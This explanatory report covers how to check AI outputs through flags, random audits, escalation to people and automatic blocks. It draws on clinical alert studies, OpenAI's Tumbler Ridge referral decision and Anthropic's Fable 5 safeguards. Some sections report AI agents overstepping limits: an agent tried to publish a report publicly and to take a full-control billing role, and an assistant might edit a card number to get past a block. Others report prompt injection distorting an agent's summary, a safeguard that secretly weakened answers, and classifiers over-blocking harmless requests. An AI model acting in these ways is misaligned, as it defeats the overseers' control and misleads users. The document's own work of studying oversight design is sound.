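The tool had much less effect in its first month. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last signal on at least one part of the visit was red. At the start this share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share left in red fell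 to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The share of visits whose first signal was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts slipped back towards the end. Several things changed at once, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software.

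The gains took time, too. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

The error reductions warrant some caution. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors rated written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

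A correct flag can fail. During the first month, AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant with low oxygen levels, who died. The pop-ups weren't reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### The 2026 trial results

Some clinicians are convinced that the tool has saved patients from serious mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have sent the child home on any other day.

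Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked for such benefits in a larger trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency referral. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

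The trial found no clear benefit to patients. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could have missed a modest benefit. The expert panel did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records as better, which agrees with the earlier study.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. This may have weakened the effect, since the first study's results improved considerably once Penda pushed clinicians to respond, but the trial didn't test that.

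### Why doctors dismiss most alerts

Hospital prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions for decades, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

Doctors can be right to override an alert. In the same review, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. They usually agreed with doctors who dismissed allergy alerts, but agreed less consistently with those who dismissed alerts for patients with poor kidney function. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns managers against relying on the override rate alone, since a doctor may be dismissing a duplicate message or a known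 exception.

At a university hospital in Alabama, though, doctors seem to override alerts more out of habit than judgement. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023, of which doctors overrode 98.9%. Many of the alerts were poor, since only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had taken the prescribed drug before. But doctors overrode 98.8% of alerts even when there was no record that the patient had ever taken the drug, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Those rates should have been noticeably lower if doctors had been weighing each alert.

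Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, suggest that doctors fail to notice some alerts, use a mental shortcut to handle others, and find that others take too much effort to interpret. Approval fatigue is a similar problem.

### What makes people act on alerts

The best evidence supports showing fewer alerts. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, the software warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in that setting. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. This outcome is more informative than an override rate because it measures what patients received. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could drop 52–70% of its allergy alerts by accounting for drugs the patient has already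 tolerated.

Ranking alerts by severity also seems to help. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, only one of which ranked its alerts. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital. Other differences between the hospitals could explain the gap, and a rate of exactly 100% may mean that doctors couldn't override those warnings, which would make them hard stops.

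Clinicians may accept alerts tailored to the individual patient more often than general ones. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the software warned about painkillers that a patient's genes make harder to break down, and clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Acceptance ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology. It was 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because the clinician had already seen the patient tolerate it.

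A hospital can also have someone else check the alerts that doctors dismiss. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, 88.2% of which prescribers overrode. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides afterwards recommended a change in 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one reviewed override in 40 led to a change. Nearly half of all the alerts came from one pairing of two types of blood thinner, so correcting a single rule could have greatly reduced the number of alerts. The retailer should look for similar rules. If "outside the 30-day window" produces half its flags and clerks dismiss nearly all of them, it should fix that rule before it hires another reviewer.

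### Sampling the outputs without a flag

Reviewing only flagged outputs shows how many flags were false alarms, but not how many errors the check missed. The Penda study could measure missed errors because doctors rated a random sample of visits, regardless of colour. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment signal was red and 34% of those where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. For the choice of tests, they found errors in 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones, so the colour did not help identify errors.

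The retailer's weekly audit can do the same job. If it sampled its 500 decisions only from the 9,330 a day that the new check leaves unmarked, it would find about one error a week.

Suppose that after four weeks the auditor has read 2,000 unmarked decisions and found 4 errors, a rate of 0.2%. That suggests the check misses about 19 errors a day. If reviewers recognise every error among the marked decisions, they find 180 a day, so the check misses about 9% of all errors. But this estimate is based on only 4 errors, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 21%. The retailer would need several more months of audits to tell a good check from a mediocre one.

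The sample has to be random. The first 500 decisions on a Monday, or 500 that an employee picks because they look interesting, could differ from the rest. It also helps if the auditor can't see which decisions the check marked, since she may review a case less carefully when she knows it has passed. The retailer can mix marked and unmarked cases in one list and hide the marks until she has finished.

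### The rule of three

An auditor who finds no errors at all still can't conclude that there are none. Let *p* be the true share of wrong outputs. The chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

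*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true error rate were above 3/*n*, an auditor would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in *n* checks. To bring 3/*n* down to 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks without an error, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

| Clean random checks | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day that 9,330 unmarked decisions could still contain |
|---|---|---|
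| 100 | 3% | 280 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 56 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two errors to about 6.3/*n*. With the retailer's current check, 3,000 unmarked decisions would contain about six errors, so the retailer has almost no chance of finding none unless it improves the check first. If it updates the assistant halfway through the audit, it has to start counting again, because the earlier results apply to a different system.

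The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only 80% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and she needs 3,750 clean checks instead of 3,000.

Penda's experience suggests that this assumption can matter far more than sample size. Its quality team audited 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to consult by clicking a button. One record had too little detail to judge, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. By the rule of three, that result implies that at most about 3% of the tool's responses were unsafe. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the second version came out, and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Of those 115 recommendations,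 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

If the true rate had been 7.8% all along, the chance of 99 clean cases in a row would have been about 1 in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation. More likely, the two groups applied different standards of harm or the cases had changed. A company can guard against differing standards by having a second, independent auditor reread part of the sample.

### When a flag is enough

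The earlier cost comparison, with its $2 reviews and $40 errors, can now include flags. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a late correction undoes. With *q* again the chance of error and *d* the catch rate, the expected cost of a flag is

2 + 40*q*(1 − *dr*).

Escalating costs 2 + 40*q*(1 − *d*) dollars, plus whatever the delay costs the customer and the retailer. For the decisions that the new check picks out, *q* is 27%, and *d* might be 80%. If late correction undoes 90% of the harm, flagging is cheaper than escalating whenever the delay would cost more than about 86 cents. If it undoes only half, that threshold rises to $4.32. If it undoes less than about 23%, the review isn't worth its $2, and the retailer would do better to escalate or release the decision.

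The same refund system can produce errors at both ends of that range. If the assistant wrongly refuses a valid $40 claim, an employee can undo nearly all the harm by paying the customer and apologising the next morning. But if it emails one customer's address to another, nobody can undo the disclosure, and a flag would only let the retailer find out afterwards.

Flagging is sufficient when the harm is reversible and someone has the job of reading the flags while it can still be reversed. For example, if the assistant suspends an account for 14 days before deletion, a flag works as long as someone reads it by day 13. That has to be a particular person's job, with time set aside for it, the authority to restore the account, and a colleague who takes over when she is on holiday.

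## Escalating outputs to a person who must decide

A customer may spend a $4,000 refund before anyone reads a flag about it, so the retailer has to hold the payment until a person decides. It also has to settle in advance who that person is, what she sees and what happens if she doesn't reply.

### One escalation, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that her new sofa arrived with a broken frame, and the assistant proposes a full refund of $4,000.

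1. The amount is above the retailer's $500 limit, which triggers an escalation.
2. The software pauses the assistant before the payment and saves its progress, so that it can continue hours later.
3. The software sends the case to a manager who may approve refunds of this size.
4. She sees the proposed payment and the evidence for it.
5. She approves it, changes the amount, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
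6. If she doesn't answer within four hours, the case goes to a second manager. The retailer keeps the money in the meantime.
7. After an approval, the software checks that nothing important has changed and makes the payment once.
8. It records who decided, when, and what was on the screen.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026), a software developer, calls the pause the easy part. He shows that common toolkits for building agents let a programmer switch it on with one line of code, but the company has to design most of the other steps itself. His advice comes from practice and he offers no data, but the failures he describes follow from how the software works.

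He would put the trigger in ordinary code that runs after the model has chosen an action, because a customer can talk a language model into ignoring an instruction but not into skipping that check. He would also require approval for every movement of money, which is stricter than the retailer needs for $40 refunds.

The approver must have permission to take the action herself. Otherwise a clerk who may refund up to $500 could pay out $4,000 by approving the assistant's proposal. Holloran checks this permission again at payment, since the approver may have changed jobs while the case was in the queue.

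An approved refund can also be paid twice. If a server crashes after sending the $4,000 but before recording the payment, it may restart, find the approved refund and pay it again. The software can prevent this by giving each proposed payment a unique number and refusing to process the same number twice. It should also check the order again before paying, because the customer's bank may have returned the money through a card dispute while the refund was awaiting approval.

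A refusal should include a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total". Without one, the assistant may simply propose the same refund again.

The rule for what happens when nobody answers in time needs the most thought. If silence counts as approval, the manager has only a veto, and if it counts as refusal, the customer loses her claim without anyone having considered it. It is usually better to pass the case to someone else and tell the customer about the delay. But sometimes waiting has the same effect as a decision. For example, if the assistant proposes stopping a delivery that looks fraudulent and the van leaves at five, waiting past five lets the delivery go ahead. If nobody has answered by then, the retailer should hold the sofa, because it can deliver a day late but probably can't recover a stolen one.

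### What the reviewer needs to see

For the broken sofa, the manager's screen might look like this.

| What she needs to know | What the screen shows | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Refund $4,000.00 of $4,000.00 paid | The payment request |
| Its target | The card that paid for the order | The payment request, checked against the order |
| The evidence | All the customer's photos, the delivery date and her earlier claims | Her messages and the order history |
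| Reversibility | "We can ask for this money back but can't take it back" | A fixed text for each type of action |
| Why it needs her | Above the $500 limit | The rule that triggered the escalation |

The assistant's own summary might read, "I'm refunding the customer because her sofa arrived damaged." That sentence would look just as reasonable if the payment were $40,000 or went to a stranger's card. The screen in Holloran's example shows "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", so a reviewer can quickly spot a mismatch that a friendly summary would hide.

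The summary is also a poor check because the model that chose the action wrote it. Instructions that an attacker hides in a customer's message can distort the explanation as well as the payment. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic classifier reads.

The evidence is harder to present than the action. Software can copy an amount from a payment request, but someone or something must select the evidence from forty messages and six photos. If the assistant does this, it may leave out the photo that shows the frame intact. The manager therefore needs access to the whole file, with a few fixed facts at the top that ordinary code has looked up. A summary can still help her navigate a long file, preferably after she reads the facts. If the summary describes a different refund from the one on the screen, she has a good reason to refuse.

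### Approving actions and approving plans

Claude Code can ask its user to approve a single command or a plan for the whole task. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, and interpreted the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan is one document about the user's own goals, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer hundreds of times a day.

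But the gap could arise even if people paid equal attention to both. A plan contains many decisions, and a single bad one is enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of steps, and the steps were independent, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

A user may also reject a plan only because they want the work done in a different order, whereas most single commands are routine and leave little to disagree about. Plans may even contribute to the low rejection rate for commands, since a user who corrects a misunderstanding at the start will see fewer bad commands later.

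The two percentages aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because they don't show how many plans and commands deserved rejection. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that people click through prompts, since most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, but it didn't test plans. A fair comparison would put the same fault in a plan and in a single prompt and count how many people noticed it in each.

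Users' settings also suggest inattention or impatience. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. If a company escalates too many small actions, its staff may switch the escalations off.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent will do if the plan fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The plans "upload the report" and "set up billing access" would have looked fine. The automatic check stopped both actions.

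The retailer can combine the two kinds of approval. Suppose a factory fault produces 300 claims for $4,000 sofas. At two minutes each, approving the refunds individually would take a manager ten hours. Instead, she could spend half an hour on a plan that sets out which photos count as proof, limits each refund to the purchase price and allows payment only to the original card. Code enforces the rules it can check, and the assistant escalates any claim that doesn't fit the plan. If 30 claims don't fit, reviewing them takes another hour, bringing her total to an hour and a half.

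A mistake in the plan would now affect the other 270 refunds, worth $1.08 million. She should check the first ten or so individually before she lets the rest go ahead.

### Asking a stronger model first

An escalation can go to another model before it goes to a person. The retailer could send doubtful cases to a stronger, more expensive model, and pass a case to an employee only if that model's confidence is also low.

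Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a weaker model should hand over a task. It should do so when the chance that its own answer will be right is below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + *rκ*/*L*.

Here *q* is the chance that the helper gets it right, *γ* the cost of asking, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *r* the number of steps the weaker model still has to take and *κ* the cost of each step. If the helper is always right and no steps remain, the cut-off equals the earlier cost threshold. It is lower when the helper is less reliable, and higher when more steps remain because handing over saves the cost of those steps.

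The same formula applies when the helper is an employee. The table below compares the expected cost of each choice for a decision the assistant is 93% likely to get right. The accuracies and prices are invented, and an error costs the full amount of the refund.

| Who decides | Cost of asking | Chance of being right | Expected cost, $40 refund | Expected cost, $4,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
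| The assistant | None | 93% | $2.80 | $280 |
| A stronger model | $0.10 | 96% | $1.70 | $160.10 |
| An employee | $2 | 99% | $2.40 | $42 |

The stronger model costs least for the small refund, and the employee costs least for the large one. A $4,000 refund should therefore go straight to the employee, unless the stronger model only prepares the case for her.

The table probably makes the stronger model look better than it is. Shaikh assumes that the stronger model's accuracy doesn't depend on the signs of trouble the weaker model has shown, but cases that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If nobody has told either model about the new 60-day return window, both will refuse the same valid claims. A stronger model that is right on only 93% of the escalated cases adds ten cents to the cost and improves nothing. The retailer's weekly audit should include some of the cases that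 the stronger model settles, since no person has seen them.

### When the agent itself decides to ask

Shaikh's agent can hand over a task partway through, whereas most systems choose a model before the work begins or check the answer once it is complete. While it works, the agent estimates its chance of success, starting from its usual success rate and updating with each new sign of how the task is going.

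Suppose the assistant gets 80% of damage claims right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Partway through a claim, it wavers between two amounts, and past records show that this happens twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones. The odds of success fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second sign of the same strength would bring them to 1 to 1, or 50%. In general, each sign multiplies the odds of success by the share of successful runs in which it appears, divided by the share of failed runs in which it appears.

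The ratios have to come from past runs with known results. The raw signs might be how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, or how much more probable its first choice is than its second. Shaikh warns against treating any such sign as a probability of error, because neither hesitation nor fluency reliably shows whether an output is correct.

Looking further before asking a person can lower the expected cost. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure about a $40 refund before it opens the customer's photos. There is a 75% chance that the photos will raise its confidence to 98%, and a 25% chance that they will lower it to 26%. The average is still 80%, but the photos help the assistant decide whether to ask. On the figures in the table, asking the employee at once costs $2.40. Opening the photos first and asking only if they lower the assistant's confidence costs $1.20 on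 average, plus the small cost of opening them.

Shaikh proves that the best policy is a cut-off on the running estimate, and that the cut-off can change from step to step. The proof assumes the signs are independent given the final result. In real models they are correlated, so five hesitations in a row may reflect one difficulty, and a system that counts them separately will overestimate the chance of failure.

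In a test on programming tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. Handing over midway gave better results for the same cost than waiting for a complete answer before deciding. The running estimate also separated good runs from bad ones more accurately as the work went on. These results confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions. The test used a fixed cut-off, so it doesn't show whether a moving one is worth the extra effort.

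Shaikh's central result is that errors in the running estimate set an upper bound on the policy's extra cost, so better calibration matters more than a better rule for handing decisions to a person. The retailer should still keep its $500 limit, because an assistant that is confident in a wrong decision won't escalate it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police. OpenAI had escalated an account rather than a single output, but its system had the same tiered structure, and the outcome of the escalation depended on the threshold for the last tier.

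The early tiers worked. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, in O'Leary's words, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

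Who made that decision is in dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that leaders overruled some who wanted to inform the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

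Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of global affairs took part or that public relations played any role. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) carries the same denial. In the statements both outlets quote, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

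The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (5 December 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the chats made public. They should help outsiders judge how clear the warning was.

A ban could keep ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but trying to make the person less dangerous required a referral, because only somebody outside the company could do that. The ban failed even at its own purpose, because the shooter opened a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026).

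"Imminent" was a demanding test for an attack eight months away, and it depended on details that a user has no need to type into a chatbot. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account.

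A lower threshold means referring more people who will not attack. If one in 1,000 accounts banned for violent content belonged to someone who would attack, referring them all would send police after 999 other people, some of whom were writing fiction or venting anger. No one knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But a referral leaves the decision to police, who can combine the chats with what they already know about a person, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could see only the chats.

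O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated system. In her letter of 26 February, she dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" earlier, so it may have begun before the attack. She doesn't mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A company that loosens a threshold should reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one, just as the retailer should recheck returns it recently refused when it extends the return window.

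OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the tiers after these changes. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk. The wording of this test has hardly changed, although the company accepts looser evidence for it. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no similar route for a reviewer who thinks a colleague was wrong not to call the police, which is the disagreement at the centre of the lawsuits.

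OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Regular reports are due from early 2027. To show whether the new threshold is better, they would need to include how many cases reached the last tier, how many OpenAI referred and what the police found.

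## Blocking outputs automatically

If a refund is blocked instead of escalated to a manager, nobody is assigned to handle it. A customer with a valid claim may then never get her money, depending on the kind of block.

### Five kinds of block

| Kind of block | Example at the retailer | Who can lift it | How a customer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The assistant may never send one customer's address to another | Nobody in the moment | Complain about the rule itself |
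| Block with an override | No refund after day 30 | An employee with authority over refunds | Ask for that employee |
| Refusal with another route | No payment to a card that didn't pay for the order, but the assistant may offer store credit | Nobody needs to, if the alternative is acceptable | Turn down the alternative and ask for a person |
| Quarantine | A suspicious email to a customer goes into a holding folder | An administrator, until the email expires | Request its release, if she knows it exists |
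| Fallback | A simpler assistant with no access to payments takes over | Staff who can exempt verified customers | Report the mistake or ask for an exemption |

Even a ban may leave a determined person a way to act. Claude Code's automatic check never approves sending code or secrets to an outside party, but Anthropic notes that users can still switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves. The retailer could similarly block its AI from sending customers' addresses but let employees send them. If two customers have received each other's parcels and agree to swap them, an employee can send the addresses from her own account, and she is then responsible for that decision.

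Hospitals call a block with an override a "hard stop". TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* gives the definitions that a Yale team used in a review of such alerts. A hard stop either prevents an action altogether or lets it proceed only if a third party allows it. A soft stop is a kind of flag, because the user can carry on without anyone else's approval once she enters a reason.

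Blocking an action and prompting the assistant to try another approach lets the work continue, but the assistant may find a different way to the same forbidden result. If it can't send money to a new card, for example, it might change the card number on the order record and try again. The check should therefore use the card number in the payment company's records, which the assistant can't edit.

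By default, Microsoft's email quarantine lets recipients view and release messages that the filter took for spam or bulk mail, but only administrators can see those it took for malware or high-confidence phishing. A recipient may therefore never learn that the filter stopped a genuine invoice. Microsoft's *Quarantined messages FAQ* explains that an administrator can let recipients request the release of these messages, but can't let them release malware themselves. After a period that the administrator sets, the message expires and Microsoft can't recover it. Like escalation, quarantine holds a message for a possible decision, but nobody is responsible for making that decision until someone asks.

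### The trial of a nearly hard stop

The best evidence on how a block affects the people it stops comes from a randomised trial (Strom et al., 2010) at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how the trial ended.

The trial was about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners either to this usual practice or to a pop-up that blocked the order.

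The pop-up was only "nearly" a hard stop because a clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for just seven alerts.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) were successful. In the comparison group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the pop-up would have appeared, and on 20 of them (13.5%) the clinician didn't reorder the drug within that time. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block (95% confidence interval 67% to 95.5% lower). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

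The university's ethics board had been so confident in the block that it questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to half the clinicians. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for unintended harm. After six months it stopped the trial because of four patients in the block group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, states that none of the four came to harm.

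Whether the block did more good than harm is unclear. If clinicians in the block group had behaved like the others, they would have held back after about 26 of their 194 alerts, so the block changed the response to about 85. But those alerts concerned only 52 patients, and four of them, or one in 13, had their treatment delayed. The ethics board knew about these delays, but nobody could observe any bleeds the block had prevented. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how much bleeding the combination caused.

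The trial also shows that giving clinicians an override may not be enough to prevent delays. Every clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy, yet two patients waited three days. The clinicians saw the pop-up, but the patients had no reason to know that software had caused the delay.

The retailer has the same problem when only the assistant receives the explanation for a block. The retailer should tell the customer that a rule has stopped her refund, which rule it was and whom to contact. It could also escalate any block on a customer's money after a day, so that she doesn't need to know how to complain.

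### What later reviews found

The Yale team's review covered 32 articles on hard stops, and most of the studies reported improvements. Of the four that compared hard stops with soft ones, three favoured the hard stop and one, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm under the two designs, a question the Philadelphia trial also left open.

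Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. TechTarget reports that three of the ten studies of users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a clinical note template that required them to state the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the block's threshold. In the third, many doctors took the fastest path through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records. A block can therefore make the information that other checks rely on less reliable.

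*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but less often in those with better designs. It improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials and in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed a trend over time. All four studies of purely passive alerts found an improvement, so a hospital may not have to interrupt or stop people to change what they do.

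Only about one study in six measured what happened to patients. Seven of those studies found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays, while one found a rise in surgical infections. Bell and colleagues add that most of the studies didn't meet their quality criteria. Overall, there is good evidence that hard stops change behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they improve health.

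### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback blocks the output of one model and releases the output of another. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers check requests for signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this a much better experience than a refusal, since Opus can still help with most of what people ask.

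The method works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. It suits advice on building a cyberattack, where the danger comes from the model's skill. A wrong refund is dangerous because the assistant has access to the payment system, and a weaker model with the same access might make more mistakes. The retailer's fallback therefore has to remove the payment tool. The customer can still ask about the return policy or arrange a collection, but the assistant can't issue refunds.

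Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that it believed were harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin." A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous requests fall near the boundary, where the classifier might miss them. The margin also protects against some attacks, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless.

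At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. The rate also varied by field. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist ran into the fallback constantly, while a web designer might never see it.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in testing. If the new version still stops everything dangerous, at least about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results had triggered some of them. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell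 whether the update also let more dangerous requests through.

Anthropic defends the original setting by arguing that a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable only for a temporary block that someone plans to revisit.

Blocking can also become stricter. After researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that stops their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It had found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so some programmers lost help for a rather small gain in safety.

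### A block that users couldn't see

According to Fortune (2026), one of Fable 5's original safeguards weakened the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying the user. A paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed this, but a researcher could still receive a deliberately poor answer and take it for the model's best.

AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. Anthropic had expected a hidden one to be narrower and to produce very few false positives.

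Keeping a block secret makes it harder to evade, but users can't appeal or report a block they don't know about. Without user reports, Anthropic would have found it harder to learn about its false positives. Secretly lowering the quality of an answer is also worse than openly refusing, because the user may rely on the bad answer.

As of December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users can respond to a block by editing the message and trying again, reporting the block as wrong, or turning off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead. People who do defensive security work can apply for verification if Opus also blocks them. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

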